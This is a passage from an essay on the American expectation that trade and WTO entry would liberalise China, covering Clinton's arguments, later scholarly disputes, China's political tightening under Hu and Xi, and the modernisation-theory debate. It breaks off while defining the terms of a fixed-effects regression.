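# The expectation that trade would liberalise China, and what its failure implies about the internet and AI

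## What American officials expected trade to do to China's politics

During the 1990s, the United States stopped threatening to restrict China's access to the American market over human rights and began supporting its entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). Most trading countries use the WTO to agree on trade rules and settle disputes about them. American officials defended the change mainly on economic grounds, but they also predicted that trade would make China freer over time. China joined the WTO in 2001 and became far richer, but the Chinese Communist Party still governs alone. Predictions about how the internet, and now artificial intelligence (AI), will affect authoritarian governments follow much of the same reasoning.

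The policy was called engagement, and under it the United States would deal with China through trade, diplomacy and exchange instead of isolating it. According to Thomas (2019), in *Matters of Record*, President George H. W. Bush introduced the word to defend keeping contact with Chinese leaders after June 1989, when the army killed pro-democracy demonstrators around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. People later hoped that engagement would bring political liberalisation or, more ambitiously, democratisation. Political liberalisation means more freedom of speech, press and association and more legal protection, with or without competitive elections. Democratisation means a change to a government that voters choose in competitive elections. A country can have considerable political freedom with little democracy, as British Hong Kong did when it had a lively press and independent courts under a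 governor appointed by London.

### From yearly renewal to permanent trade relations

The quarrel in Washington was about China's most-favoured-nation (MFN) status. Despite its name, this was the standard tariff treatment that the United States gave to virtually every country, as Secretary of State Madeleine Albright explained to senators in 1997 (*Secretary of State Madeleine K. Albright Statement before the Senate Finance Committee*). The Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974 required countries with state-controlled economies to meet conditions on emigration to get MFN status, and from 1980 the president renewed a waiver for China every year. After 1989 the renewal became a yearly fight about repression in China. Congress voted twice to attach conditions, and President Bush vetoed both bills.

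President Bill Clinton at first sided with Congress. In the *Statement on Most-Favored-Nation Trade Status for China* (1993), he renewed MFN for twelve months and made any further renewal depend on significant progress on human rights. Under the White House's *Executive Order 12850*, the secretary of state could recommend renewal only if he found that it would promote freedom of emigration and that China was keeping a 1992 agreement on prison labour. He also had to judge whether China had made overall progress on five other matters: adherence to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the release of people imprisoned for non-violent expression, the humane treatment of prisoners, the protection of Tibet's religious and cultural heritage, and foreign broadcasting into China.

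A year later Secretary of State Warren Christopher reported that China had not made that progress. Clinton renewed MFN anyway and, in *The President's News Conference* (1994), cut the link between trade status and human rights. He argued that no other country had joined the United States in the policy, that no great nation likes to appear to do the right thing only under foreign pressure, and that contact and growth would achieve more in the long run, as they had in Taiwan and Korea. He kept the sanctions that dated from Tiananmen and banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition. The Independent reported that American businesses, then exporting $8 billion of goods a year to China, had pressed him not to endanger their position there. Clinton denied that he was caving in.

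Under the 1993 order, access to the American market was a reward that Washington could withhold until Chinese leaders changed their conduct. After the reversal in 1994, the argument for trade relied on trade itself to bring about much of that change.

In November 1999 American and Chinese negotiators agreed terms for China's entry into the WTO. Charlene Barshefsky, the US Trade Representative, listed them in a lecture at West Point, *Trade and American National Security* (2000). China would cut its average industrial tariff from 24.6 per cent in 1997 to 9.4 per cent by 2005, open telecommunications, banking and many other services to foreign firms, and stop making investors hand over technology. The United States offered no new access to its own market. It only had to make permanent the trade status that China already received, because WTO members must give one another that status without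 a yearly review. The permanent status was called permanent normal trade relations (PNTR). Congress had replaced "most-favoured-nation" with "normal trade relations" in some statutes in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status*.

China could join the WTO without Congress's approval, so the vote on permanent normal trade relations decided only whether American firms would share in the concessions. The House passed the bill on 24 May 2000 by 237 votes to 197, and the Senate passed it on 19 September by 83 to 15. Clinton signed it in October, and China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001.

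### The speech of 8 March 2000

Clinton made the fullest case for PNTR at a graduate school of Johns Hopkins University in Washington, on the day he sent the bill to Congress. The speech, *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (2000), opens with tariffs, exports and jobs. Clinton said that most critics did not seriously dispute the economic gains, but objected to rewarding a government that violated labour and human rights, threatened Taiwan and sold dangerous weapons. He accepted that description, and agreed that China was a one-party state that denied its citizens free speech and religious expression. He disagreed with the critics about what would improve matters, and described four separate routes from trade to political change.

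One way American officials expected trade to change China's politics was through prosperity. Joining the WTO would bring China more economic freedom, and more of its most capable people would start companies or work for foreign ones that paid better and treated them with more respect. People who had grown used to achieving their ambitions would then want influence over public affairs. Clinton predicted that "they will demand a greater say."

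Another expected route to political change was through the workplace. Until recently, Clinton said, nearly every Chinese citizen had lived in state housing and worked in a state factory or farm, and the state workplace also ran the school, the clinic and the shop. That arrangement gave the party much of its power, since a person who displeased it could lose far more than a wage. He expected foreign competition to shrink the state firms, which in 2000 still took nearly 60 per cent of investment and 80 per cent of business lending, and their workers to leave faster. The government would then have "fewer instruments" with which to control people's lives. This mechanism does not depend on rising prosperity, because a worker who loses a state factory job may be poorer and still be less dependent on the party.

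Clinton gave the example of Shenyang, a city where state factories were closing. When the local government could not pay a bonus that Beijing had promised, residents protested. Officials responded by letting some citizens vote in local elections, with candidates picked by the party. A party official said the aim was to improve social control by giving the masses a say. Clinton predicted that the official would find the genie of freedom hard to put back in its bottle. But the official's explanation is also consistent with the opposite prediction, that a little managed participation helps a government keep order.

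A third mechanism was legal. For the first time, some of China's most important decisions would be subject to review by the WTO, which had 135 members and binding dispute settlement. When opponents said that China would break its promises, Clinton replied that other members also flouted rulings, citing the disputes over bananas and beef, and that a system of rules was still better than none. But the WTO judges trade disputes, so its rulings would not by themselves secure citizens' rights. Barshefsky tried to connect the two at West Point, but she said only that membership "can" become a foundation for the rule of law and a precedent for accepting international standards in other fields. She named no provision of the agreement that would bring this about.

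Then there was the internet. The number of internet addresses in China had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and Clinton expected it to pass 20 million by the end of 2000. WTO entry would abolish tariffs on information technology by 2005 and make the tools of communication cheaper. The Chinese government was trying to crack down, he conceded, and he wished it luck: that was "like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall." He went on to treat the crackdown as proof of how much the new technology threatened the status quo. On that reasoning evidence of control counted in favour of the prediction, at a time when nobody yet knew whether the controls would work. (They did, to a degree that few in the audience can have expected.)

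Under these theories, prosperity and the internet would make Chinese people want more freedom and help them ask for it, the decline of state employment would leave the party less able to refuse, and outside rules would get officials used to limits. Clinton could point to local voting as a political concession already made. Most of the country's villages held elections, and Shenyang had a limited form of local voting that he called a first step. He treated further political reform as a decision for China's leaders, which the United States could only influence. WTO membership, he said, would not create a free society overnight or guarantee that China would "choose political reform." But he expected economic change to make Chinese leaders face that choice sooner and to strengthen the case for reform.

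Clinton made the speech's strongest claim a few lines before that last hedge, when he said that in the knowledge economy, economic innovation and political empowerment "will inevitably go hand in hand", whether anyone liked it or not. The claim is compatible with the hedge because a government could refuse political reform and lose innovation as a result. Clinton had made the same argument two years earlier in *Remarks at the National Geographic Society* (1998), saying that China would reach its full potential only if its people had the freedom to speak, publish, associate and worship. He hedged on timing and on what the leaders would decide, but he did not allow for a China that innovated, grew rich and stayed politically closed.

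### What officials promised

The journalist James Mann, who lived in China in the mid and late 1980s and covered the crackdown, considered three futures for the country in his short 2007 book *The China Fantasy*. Sinocism's *Interview with James Mann on engagement and US-China relations* sets them out. In the "soothing scenario", trade brings capitalism, then political liberalisation and eventually democracy. In the "upheaval scenario", China falls into chaos and collapse. Mann thought Americans were neglecting a third scenario, in which China in twenty-five or thirty years might be wealthier, more powerful and fully part of the world economy, but still have a one-party government that repressed organised dissent.

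Mann complained that American elites had convinced the public of the soothing story. In Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed*, he separates two meanings of engagement. Under Bush, the word meant going to meetings and talking. Under Clinton, it also came to mean opening up China's political system. Mann argues that Clinton needed this argument to persuade Congress to renew China's trade benefits, and that it suited the mood after the fall of the Berlin Wall. In his view, political change was never a real possibility, because the party was not going to give up power and had in 1989 removed Zhao Ziyang, the leader associated with reform from within.

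The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston regards this version of events as a caricature. *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2019), written when Washington had largely come to call engagement a failure, argues that officials did expect a freer society, with more varied interests, more choice of work and way of life, and more demand for a responsive government. They did not think that political liberalisation, let alone democratisation, would follow automatically, because it depended on the party's own interests and on continued pressure from outside. Johnston adds that the expectation about society proved fairly accurate, since surveys of attitudes, though they don't measure the government's conduct, tend to find more liberal views among educated urban youth and among Chinese people with closer ties to the world economy.

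His quotations are good evidence, and the originals support most of them. Albright told the Senate in June 1997 that progress on human rights would be "gradual, at best, and is by no means inevitable." Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, said in October 1997 that commercial diplomacy was not an adequate human rights policy. He repeated the point a month before Clinton's speech, in *Remarks by Samuel R. Berger at The Business Roundtable* (2000), and called for outside support for China's human rights struggle as well as pressure from within. Clinton made both points in March. (In the official text he says that PNTR is not in itself a human rights "problem", but the transcript in CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* has "policy", which makes better sense.) In his State of the Union address that January, he had said of China's direction,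 "we don't know where it's going."

Other statements, mostly Clinton's, fit Johnston's reading badly. In January 1997 a reporter asked Clinton whether engagement had failed, given that the State Department was about to report that China had no active dissidents left outside prison or exile. Clinton admitted that he had hoped for more progress. But he said economic change and information from abroad would still "increase the sphere of liberty over time", and that nobody in China could hold that back, just as the Berlin Wall had eventually fallen. "I just think it's inevitable," he said. Johnston takes this as a forecast of pressure on the regime, not of democracy. He also quotes the phrase as "spirit of liberty", as did Taiwan Communiqué (1997), a newsletter of the time, but the official text in *Public Papers of the Presidents* (1997) has "sphere". The difference matters a little, because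 a larger sphere of liberty means people are in fact freer, while "spirit" could refer only to their attitudes. The comparison with Berlin is even harder to read as being only about attitudes. Two days later, the newsletter reports, a New York Times editorial warned against basing a passive policy on such an optimistic prospect.

On 11 June 1998, at the National Geographic Society, Clinton denied that commerce alone would "inevitably lead to greater openness and freedom", though he also said that, as China joined the world, "the world will bring freedom to China." Eight days later, in an *Interview With Chinese Journalists* (1998), he said that the changes under way in China "inevitably will lead to a more open society with more freedom of expression." Johnston's own definition of political liberalisation includes freedom of speech, so by that definition Clinton was calling political liberalisation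 inevitable. The word "alone" probably explains the apparent contradiction. Clinton did not think trade was enough by itself, but he did think, at least at times, that trade, technology and outside pressure together would inevitably make China freer.

Officials did sometimes speak of democratisation. Bush wrote in a 1998 book, which Thomas quotes, that once people have commercial incentives "the move to democracy becomes inexorable." Johnston reports in a note a remark that Berger made in October 2000, a few months after Mexico's long-ruling party lost the presidency. Berger said that the North American trade agreement had eroded the economic base of one-party rule in Mexico, and that WTO membership, with outside support for human rights, could help do the same in China. Johnston also quotes Robert Zoellick, deputy secretary of state under George W. Bush, as saying in 2005 that "Closed politics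 cannot be a permanent feature of Chinese society." Johnston stresses that Zoellick did not call reform inevitable, though saying that closed politics cannot be permanent comes close.

Mann also overstates what Clinton said. Clinton never promised competitive national elections, and in March 2000 he used "inevitably" to link innovation with empowerment, not contact with political change, as Mann has it. Mann's suggested motive is too simple as well. Clinton did not invent the argument to win the trade votes, since he was already voicing the hope in May 1993, on the day he threatened to withdraw China's trade status. He spoke then of a new middle class turning its television antennae towards Hong Kong to watch CNN, and of mobile phones and fax machines that carried "implicit notions of freer communications." He may still have emphasised the argument more when he needed the votes. Thomas, who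 compares the 2000 speech with three earlier and more cautious ones, thinks it plausible that Clinton stressed the emotive arguments because Congress was sceptical.

Officials could expect trade to liberalise China without making that a goal of policy. Thomas finds that Clinton's yearly national security strategies called for progress on human rights in China but never mentioned democratisation there as an aim. They concentrated on weapons, Korea, Taiwan and markets. Johnston quotes Chas Freeman, a diplomat who worked on China policy for decades, as saying that American policy aimed almost entirely at China's external behaviour, whatever the public may have hoped. Johnston uses this to argue that nobody can fairly blame engagement for missing a goal it barely pursued. The same evidence also supports Mann, because if policymakers were working for one thing while the public hoped for another,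 the speeches contributed to that gap.

Some people pointed to that gap at the time. In January 2000 the foreign-policy writer Robert Kagan noticed that the administration had opened its campaign for PNTR and announced a United Nations resolution condemning China in the same week. In *Clinton's China Two-Step* (2000) he quoted the State Department's account of how China had stepped up its crackdown the previous year on dissent, unregistered churches, the Falun Gong spiritual movement, the press and the internet. Kagan thought officials who had called trade an antidote to oppression were now admitting that it was not working. He asked them to concede that "trade with China is not about democracy; it's about trade."

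Some supporters of the bill were almost as blunt. Robert Kapp, head of the US-China Business Council, lobbied for PNTR but testified in April that it "is not going to create a multi-party electoral democracy in Beijing", bring in judicial review or free any prisoner. Two days after Clinton's speech, Barshefsky (2000) spoke only of "the possibility that broader reforms come about" in *USTR Barshefsky Briefing on China Trade Relations*.

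Several people with the most at stake still backed the agreement. Ren Wanding, whom the Chinese government had imprisoned more than once, told reporters that the sky had been black and was now light. Martin Lee, the leader of Hong Kong's Democratic Party, supported PNTR even though he could not enter mainland China. In remarks that the White House published, an official recalled Lee explaining his support by asking, "what's the alternative?" Clinton took such support as a sign that the bet was sound, but Lee's question shows only that he thought the other policies were worse.

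Clinton expected economic opening to loosen political control in China, but he had heard Jiang Zemin argue that political control had made the opening possible. At their joint press conference in October 1997, a reporter asked Jiang whether he had any regrets about Tiananmen (*The President's News Conference with President Jiang Zemin of China*, 1997). Jiang answered that a country of more than 1.2 billion people could not have carried out its economic reform and opening without social and political stability, and that the measures of 1989 had secured it. Clinton replied that on human rights the Chinese government was on the wrong side of history.

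## How China's politics changed, and how the party guarded against change

China's political system did not liberalise after the country joined the WTO in 2001, and by most accounts it is more closed now than it was then. Two organisations that rate political freedom independently, using different methods, both put China near the bottom. Their ratings show the outcome but little of what happened in between, when villagers, reporters and lawyers gained some room to act and then lost most of it.

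### What the ratings record

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, draws on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and has two components. One covers elections and the freedoms that make them meaningful, such as freedom to speak, publish and form parties. The other covers the limits that courts, legislatures and the law place on the government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives China 0.04 for 2025, ranking it 171st of 179 countries and territories. Belarus, Afghanistan and North Korea are among the eight below it.

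V-Dem reports no change in China's index since 2015 that is both substantial and statistically significant. Using V-Dem's data, Johnston concluded in 2019 that there had been "essentially no change" in civil and political rights over the longer period of engagement, with considerable regression in some areas under Xi Jinping, who became party leader in late 2012.

Freedom House, an American organisation, scores each country out of 100, using ten questions about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties, each worth up to four points. It has classed China as "Not Free" since its first survey in 1973, according to Democracy Web's *Freedom of Expression*. China scored 14 in the 2018 edition, as Yang reported in *China Seeks to Export Growing Repression, Lack of Freedom at Home*, then 11 in 2019 and 10 in 2020, according to *Freedom in the World 2020*. It scored 9 in the latest edition,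 *Freedom in the World 2026*, which covers events of 2025.

China's total of 9 includes a political rights score of minus 2. It earns one point in that category, for its safeguards against corruption. Freedom House then deducts three points because the authorities are deliberately changing the ethnic make-up of regions such as Xinjiang, where they have interned more than a million Uyghurs and members of other Turkic minorities. Without the deduction, the total would be 12.

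Both measures register change poorly in a country like China. Tiezzi (2025) points out in *China's Slide Into Dictatorship* that China scored so low even in its freer years that it had little room to fall. A newspaper that can expose a corrupt county official but not a corrupt minister is still censored, and a scale built to compare China with Denmark hardly distinguishes it from one that can expose neither. V-Dem's margin of uncertainty for China is about a quarter of the score, so a small real change could easily fall within it. Hong Kong, which V-Dem rates separately, had further to fall, and V-Dem records a significant decline there since 2015, to 0.14.

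The ratings also miss much of what changed in private life. Freedom House's civil liberties questions do cover personal autonomy, and 10 of China's 11 points on them come from outside freedom of expression and belief. But V-Dem's index covers elections, public freedoms and limits on government, and barely measures whether people can choose a job or travel abroad. A third index, from the Atlantic Council, combines economic freedom with political and legal freedom. According to *China must spread its wealth to reach equality* (Kao, 2024), China's score on that index rose slightly between 2000 and 2009 but has fallen overall since 1995. The rise coincides with WTO entry, though part of it may be in economic freedom.

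### What opened, and how it closed again

For most people, private life probably changed the most. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who served in the Clinton administration, recalls in Asialink's *What killed US-China engagement?* (2024) that many experts thought Chinese citizens had more personal freedom than at any time in the country's history. He lists freer travel, more foreign contacts, a broader range of published views and the appearance of human rights groups. Clinton had travel and choice of work in mind when he spoke of the state losing its hold on daily life. These freedoms can grow a good deal without any political liberalisation, since a person who can choose her employer may still go to prison for founding a party.

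Village elections came closer to politics. After a decade of trials, a 1998 law made direct elections for village committees permanent. The committees manage village land and money, so the votes mattered to residents. But the committees sit below the lowest level of government, and the party kept its own secretary in each village.

In 2011 the people of Wukan, a village in the southern province of Guangdong, rose up against local officials who had arranged to seize their land. The police cracked down, but the villagers held out. The provincial authorities then took the villagers' side and let them elect a new committee. In a video that circulated widely online, one of the officials whom the villagers blamed complained that ordinary people had "bigger and bigger appetites" and were becoming harder to control, which is close to what Clinton had predicted. Five years later the elected village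 head called for new protests over land. Villagers told Al Jazeera that this time police arrested more than 100 people within a few hours and beat old women and children.

Tiezzi thinks the press explains much of the difference. In 2011 reporters could reach Wukan, and the publicity made the crackdown too embarrassing to continue. By 2016 the police were detaining reporters or chasing them away. The comparison is useful because the village and the grievance were the same, but the national leadership had also changed, so we can't tell from this case how much the press mattered by itself. Elsewhere the elections formally continue, but according to Freedom House, independent candidates often face intimidation, fraud and sometimes detention that keep them off the ballot or out of office.

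The government also became somewhat more transparent. From May 2008, national rules let citizens ask government offices for unpublished information, though Freedom House now finds that the rules do not effectively compel anyone to answer. Some opening continued after Xi took over. The Supreme People's Court opened an online database of judgments in 2013, but later disclosed that it had been adding fewer documents since late 2021. The court claims that additions have since recovered, to 8.1 million documents in the first eleven months of 2024, but analysts have questioned that figure.

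Journalists had gained more room than the law gave them. In the early 2000s private, profit-seeking companies entered the media business, and editors found that readers wanted stories about unsafe food and crooked local officials. In 2003 the Southern Metropolis Daily, a newspaper in Guangzhou, reported that a young migrant named Sun Zhigang had died after a beating in a detention centre for people without residence papers. Three legal scholars petitioned the national legislature, and within two months of the report the government abolished that whole system of detention. (One of the three, Xu Zhiyong, received a fourteen-year sentence for subversion in 2023.)

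The limits became clear in January 2013, weeks after Xi took office. Southern Weekly, another Guangdong newspaper, had prepared a new year's editorial calling for respect for the rights in China's constitution. Provincial censors rewrote it as praise for the party without telling the staff. Staff who protested publicly lost their jobs or their rank, as did journalists elsewhere who supported them. In 2016 Xi told the media to take "party" as their surname. To keep official accreditation, journalists must now take 90 hours of training a year on the party's goals for the media. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted at least 50 journalists in Chinese prisons in December 2025.

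Rights lawyers also asked courts to enforce guarantees that were written in Chinese law but often ignored in practice. They rarely won, but each case drew attention to those guarantees. Starting on 9 July 2015, the authorities rounded up more than 300 people connected with this work. Tiezzi calls them all lawyers, but the usual count includes legal assistants and activists. Many received long prison sentences, and the most progressive law firms closed. Ten years later, people the police had released still reported repeated evictions and bans on leaving the country.

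China also reversed its limit on how long a president could serve. The 1982 constitution allowed two five-year terms, and Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao each left the presidency after two. In March 2018 the national legislature removed the limit. The presidency has little power of its own, and no written rule had ever limited the terms of the party's general secretary, who holds the real power. But the presidential limit had publicly signalled that the top leader would leave at a predictable time. Xi took a third term as general secretary in 2022 and as president in 2023.

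Hong Kong had more freedom than the rest of China, and it lost the most. On 30 June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the city without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. The law created broadly worded crimes of secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, punishable by up to life in prison. Beijing then rewrote the election rules so that only people the authorities judge to be "patriots" may stand. Apple Daily, a popular pro-democracy newspaper, closed under official pressure, the authorities banned the yearly vigil for the dead of Tiananmen, and academics and politicians who had led protests went to prison. Martin Lee, who had supported PNTR, was in his eighties when a court convicted him in 2021 of joining an unauthorised march.

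### "Peaceful evolution"

Chinese leaders had heard the theory behind engagement long before Clinton spoke about it. In speeches in 1957 and 1958, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, proposed using peaceful means to speed up change inside communist countries and shorten the life of communism. Mao Zedong ordered senior officials to study the speeches. "Peaceful evolution" became the party's name for the danger that trade, culture and foreign ideas would change its system from within. Mao considered it a more deceptive threat than an open attack.

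The party's fear of "peaceful evolution" had some basis in American policy, though after the Cold War the phrase could sound like a conspiracy theory, and Chinese officials have often used it to dismiss any criticism of their human rights record. An essay published by LSE (2020) quotes Secretary of State Warren Christopher announcing in 1993 that the United States sought "a broad, peaceful evolution in China from communism to democracy" by encouraging economic and political liberalisation. Christopher may not have known the history of the phrase, but he used the party's own term for what it feared. His statement is also evidence against the claim that American officials never made democratisation an aim.

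Party leaders agreed that the protests of 1989 were dangerous but disagreed about the remedy. Chen Yun, a veteran economic planner, and other conservatives blamed Deng Xiaoping's reforms and the two party leaders who had carried them out, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang. They wanted to add resistance to peaceful evolution to the party's existing central task of economic development. Deng wanted to restore order and then continue economic reform. He largely won the argument after his 1992 tour of southern China, during which he called for faster growth. The party therefore entered the 1990s with a policy of opening the economy while guarding against the political effects that Washington hoped for.

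The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 gave party researchers a second case to study. Li Jingjie, who directed an institute on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, drew eight lessons from it. Several were liberal by the party's standards. He wanted the party to concentrate on growth, learn from capitalist countries, raise living standards, treat intellectuals fairly, fight corruption and include some political reform. On this reading, the Soviet party fell partly because it was rigid and its people were poor. Xi Jinping has emphasised other causes. In internal remarks that leaked after a trip to Guangdong in December 2012, he said that the Soviet party had lost faith in its ideals and control of its army, and that in the end nobody had stood up to defend it. A leader who believes this would see tolerating rival ideas as a threat even when the economy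 is doing well.

In April 2013 the party's General Office, which handles the leadership's documents, sent officials a notice known as Document No. 9. It listed seven dangerous trends:

- promoting Western constitutional democracy, including the separation of powers and independent courts
- promoting "universal values"
- promoting civil society
- promoting neoliberalism, meaning full privatisation and free markets
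- promoting the Western idea of journalism, free of party control
- "historical nihilism", meaning criticism of the party's past
- questioning the reform policy or the socialist character of the system

The list reads almost like a reply to Clinton's speech. Richer citizens would need independent courts, a free press and civic associations to turn their demands into pressure on a government, and the General Office told officials to deny these ideas a platform. In 2015 a Beijing court sentenced Gao Yu, a journalist in her seventies, to seven years in prison for leaking the document abroad. An appeal court later reduced the term to five.

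The party next moved to control foreign support. Samuel Berger had called for outside support for human rights in China, and some of it came from foreign foundations and charities that trained lawyers and funded small Chinese groups. Many of these foreign organisations had operated for years without clear legal status, which officials tolerated. A law that took effect on 1 January 2017 required foreign non-governmental organisations to register with the police and find an approved Chinese body to sponsor them. Police may enter their offices, question their staff and examine their accounts. The law also forbids Chinese groups from taking money from a foreign organisation that has not registered or filed its activities. Organisations working on health or the environment could usually find a sponsor, but those working on legal rights found it much harder because few official bodies wanted to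 be responsible for them.

The party also paid for a great deal of policing. It calls preventing protest and unrest "stability maintenance", and over time this came to include watching known petitioners, paying off aggrieved residents and, above all in Xinjiang, mass surveillance. China's 2011 budget set aside about 624 billion yuan for public security, slightly more than the 601 billion for defence. The comparison attracted attention abroad, but the public security figure includes ordinary police work, courts and prisons, and no published figure separates out the cost of political control. Most foreign analysts also think the official defence figure is too low.

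Economic growth made such spending much easier to afford. China's economy grew by roughly 10 per cent a year through the 2000s, according to CFR Education's *After WTO Accession*. At that rate an economy becomes 2.6 times as large in ten years, so a government can spend 2.6 times as much on police without taking a larger share of national income. Growth probably did strengthen citizens in their dealings with the state, but it also strengthened the state, which none of Clinton's four routes took into account.

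### Whether the reversal had to happen

One explanation, held by James Mann, is that the party would never have given up power, whoever led it and whatever the United States did. The record since 1989 gives this view a good deal of support. Every leader from Deng to Xi warned against peaceful evolution, and none allowed organised opposition. Many Chinese people remember the Hu Jintao years as relatively free, and they were, but even then a peaceful call for democracy could lead to a long prison sentence. In December 2008, some 300 intellectuals and activists published Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional government and free elections. A year later a court sentenced Liu Xiaobo, one of its main authors, to eleven years in prison.

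Jude Blanchette, an American specialist on Chinese politics, thinks this account makes the outcome look more certain than it was. In *Perhaps No One Lost China*, published in Cato Unbound just after the end of term limits, he argues that the party changed course in the mid-2000s because of particular events. Popular uprisings had just removed governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, and Charter 08 seemed to bring the same danger to China. The 2008 Beijing Olympics encouraged nationalism, and the financial crisis that year discredited Chinese economists who had held up the West as a model. Hu's collective leadership looked weak. In 2012 Bo Xilai, an ambitious provincial leader, fell from power, and his case exposed splits at the top. Each of these helped those in the party who wanted more control.

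In 2007 Li Keqiang was competing with Xi to succeed Hu. Blanchette suggests that if Li had won, China might well have taken a different path, "even if it wasn't going to be democratic or liberal". Blanchette also points out that many Chinese officials and scholars had wanted reform for their own reasons. Zhao Ziyang, for example, proposed separating the party from the government when he led the party in the 1980s.

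Zhao's career complicates both sides' arguments. A reformer reached the top of the party, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the system only produces men like Xi. But party elders could remove such a leader when the danger seemed great enough, as they did in 1989, and Zhao was kept under house arrest until he died. A leader who wanted to loosen control had to win the post and then keep it, even though the people who could remove him had the most to lose from looser control.

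Blanchette's dates also weaken accounts that attribute the turn mainly to Xi. If it began in the mid-2000s, it began under Hu, and the party was already tightening when Xi took over. Asialink's essay puts the break at a similar point, since Nye thinks the financial crisis convinced Chinese elites that America was in decline, though he is writing mostly about foreign policy. The events on Blanchette's list also don't explain the turn on their own. An uprising in Ukraine alarmed Beijing because party leaders already believed that Western contact could bring down governments like theirs. A ruling party without that belief might not have seen the uprising as a threat to itself.

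But fear of peaceful evolution does not by itself explain why the party tightened control when it did, or so severely, because the party had the same fear throughout the years when it let villages vote, newspapers investigate and lawyers sue. Leadership explains more of the timing and severity. The removal of term limits benefited one man, Xi Jinping, and the party did not need it to stay in power, since it had already run two orderly successions under the old arrangement.

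The party's channels for consulting the public are another example. Officials had long regarded these as useful because they brought out complaints before they turned into unrest, so even a leadership interested only in survival had reasons to keep them open. But Tiezzi cites Zhuoran Li, a researcher on Chinese politics, who finds that under Xi the party came to see them as a threat and obstructed them, even while a 2021 government white paper described China as a democracy that works.

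The two explanations account for different parts of the outcome. The party's refusal to risk its monopoly on power probably ruled out democratisation in this period under any leader it was likely to choose. Limited political liberalisation was possible, because it had already begun, and a different leader might have preserved more of it. Nobody can test that directly, and the record of Li Keqiang, who served as Xi's premier for ten years and died in 2023, is weak evidence of how he would have ruled, because he was a subordinate.

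## Whether higher incomes lead to democracy, and why they did not in China

Clinton's prediction that richer citizens would demand a greater say drew on modernisation theory, the claim, several decades old, that economic development makes democracy more likely to arise or to survive. Under this theory, a determined ruling party could delay political change but not prevent it. Much of the debate about the theory concerns the difference between these two effects. China had no democracy to preserve, so only the claim that development helps democracy arise could support Clinton's hopes.

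### Two readings of Lipset

The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset gave the theory its classic statement in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959). Wealth, industry, city life and schooling tend to grow together, and Lipset thought that democracy went with them. Other writers have filled in the steps, which Treisman (2019), in *Economic Development and Democracy*, brings together. Schools teach people to organise and negotiate, and create readers for newspapers. Skilled work gives people practice in deciding things for themselves. A growing middle class has property to protect and can bargain with the government over taxes. The rich may also resist less, because Lipset supposed that in a wealthy country they would hardly miss what a democracy took from them. (Treisman doubts this last step, since poor voters need not stop at a little.)

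Richer countries are more often democratic. Carles Boix reports in *Democracy, Development and the International System* (2011) that income per head alone is enough to tell democracies from dictatorships in 91 per cent of yearly observations before the First World War and 76 per cent after the Second. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, pointed out two possible explanations. Development might cause dictatorships to give way to democracy. Or dictatorships might fall for reasons unrelated to income, such as a lost war or the death of a founder, and development might only help the resulting democracies last. New democracies would then mostly collapse in poor countries and survive in rich ones, so after some decades most rich countries would be democracies even though wealth had not made them so. Lipset had written that richer nations have a better chance to "sustain democracy",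 which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

Przeworski and Limongi examined 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990, measuring income in 1985 dollars adjusted for local prices. Income had a very strong effect on whether a democracy survived. A democracy with an income below $1,000 per head had a 12.5 per cent chance of falling in any given year, which implies an expected life of about eight years. No democracy fell at an income above $6,055 per head, Argentina's level in 1975, although 32 democracies spent a total of 736 years above it.

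The pattern for dictatorships was less regular. Their yearly chance of giving way to democracy rose from 0.7 per cent at incomes below $1,000 to 6.4 per cent between $5,000 and $6,000, then fell to 3.3 per cent above $7,000. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that there were "no grounds to believe that economic development breeds democracies."

That was a strong conclusion, given that the chance of a transition rises ninefold before it falls. Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, replied that if development does turn dictatorships into democracies, few dictatorships will be left at high incomes, too few to estimate much from. The 3.3 per cent comes from one transition in thirty country-years. They also objected to starting in 1950, when 17 of the 20 countries with incomes above $4,000 were already democracies. Using data going back to 1850, they found that before 1925 the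 yearly chance of a transition rose from under 5 per cent at $1,000 to over 20 per cent at $3,500. After 1945 the effect was modest. They attributed this partly to the Soviet Union, which blocked democracy in Eastern Europe however developed those countries became, and the estimated effect roughly doubled when they left out the countries under Soviet control.

Boix and Stokes make the stronger argument in this exchange, but much of their evidence comes from the history of Western Europe, and their estimates for 1950 to 1990 are a closer guide to China. In those estimates, a dictatorship's yearly chance of becoming a democracy rises with income from about 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. Even at 6 per cent, a dictatorship has a slightly better than even chance of lasting another ten years. Someone who accepted that development causes democratisation therefore still had little reason to expect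 it in China by any particular date.

### Comparing a country with its own past

A comparison between rich and poor countries can mislead in another way. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but its history may have made it both. Modernisation theory predicts that Colombia will become more democratic as Colombia becomes richer. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, tested that prediction with fixed effects, a statistical method that compares each country with itself over time and so removes its lasting differences from others. Without some optional extra variables, their equation is:

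dᵢₜ = α dᵢₜ₋₁ + γ yᵢₜ₋₁ + μₜ + δᵢ + uᵢₜ

The letter i stands for a country and t for a period, in most of their tests a step of five years. The other terms are:

- dᵢₜ is the country's democracy score, from 0 to 1, which they took mainly from Freedom House's ratings of political rights
- dᵢₜ₋₁ is its score one period earlier, and α measures how far scores persist
- yᵢₜ₋₁ is the natural logarithm of its income per head one period earlier, and γ measures the effect of income, which is the number in dispute
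- μₜ is the year effect, which covers anything that moved scores in all countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War
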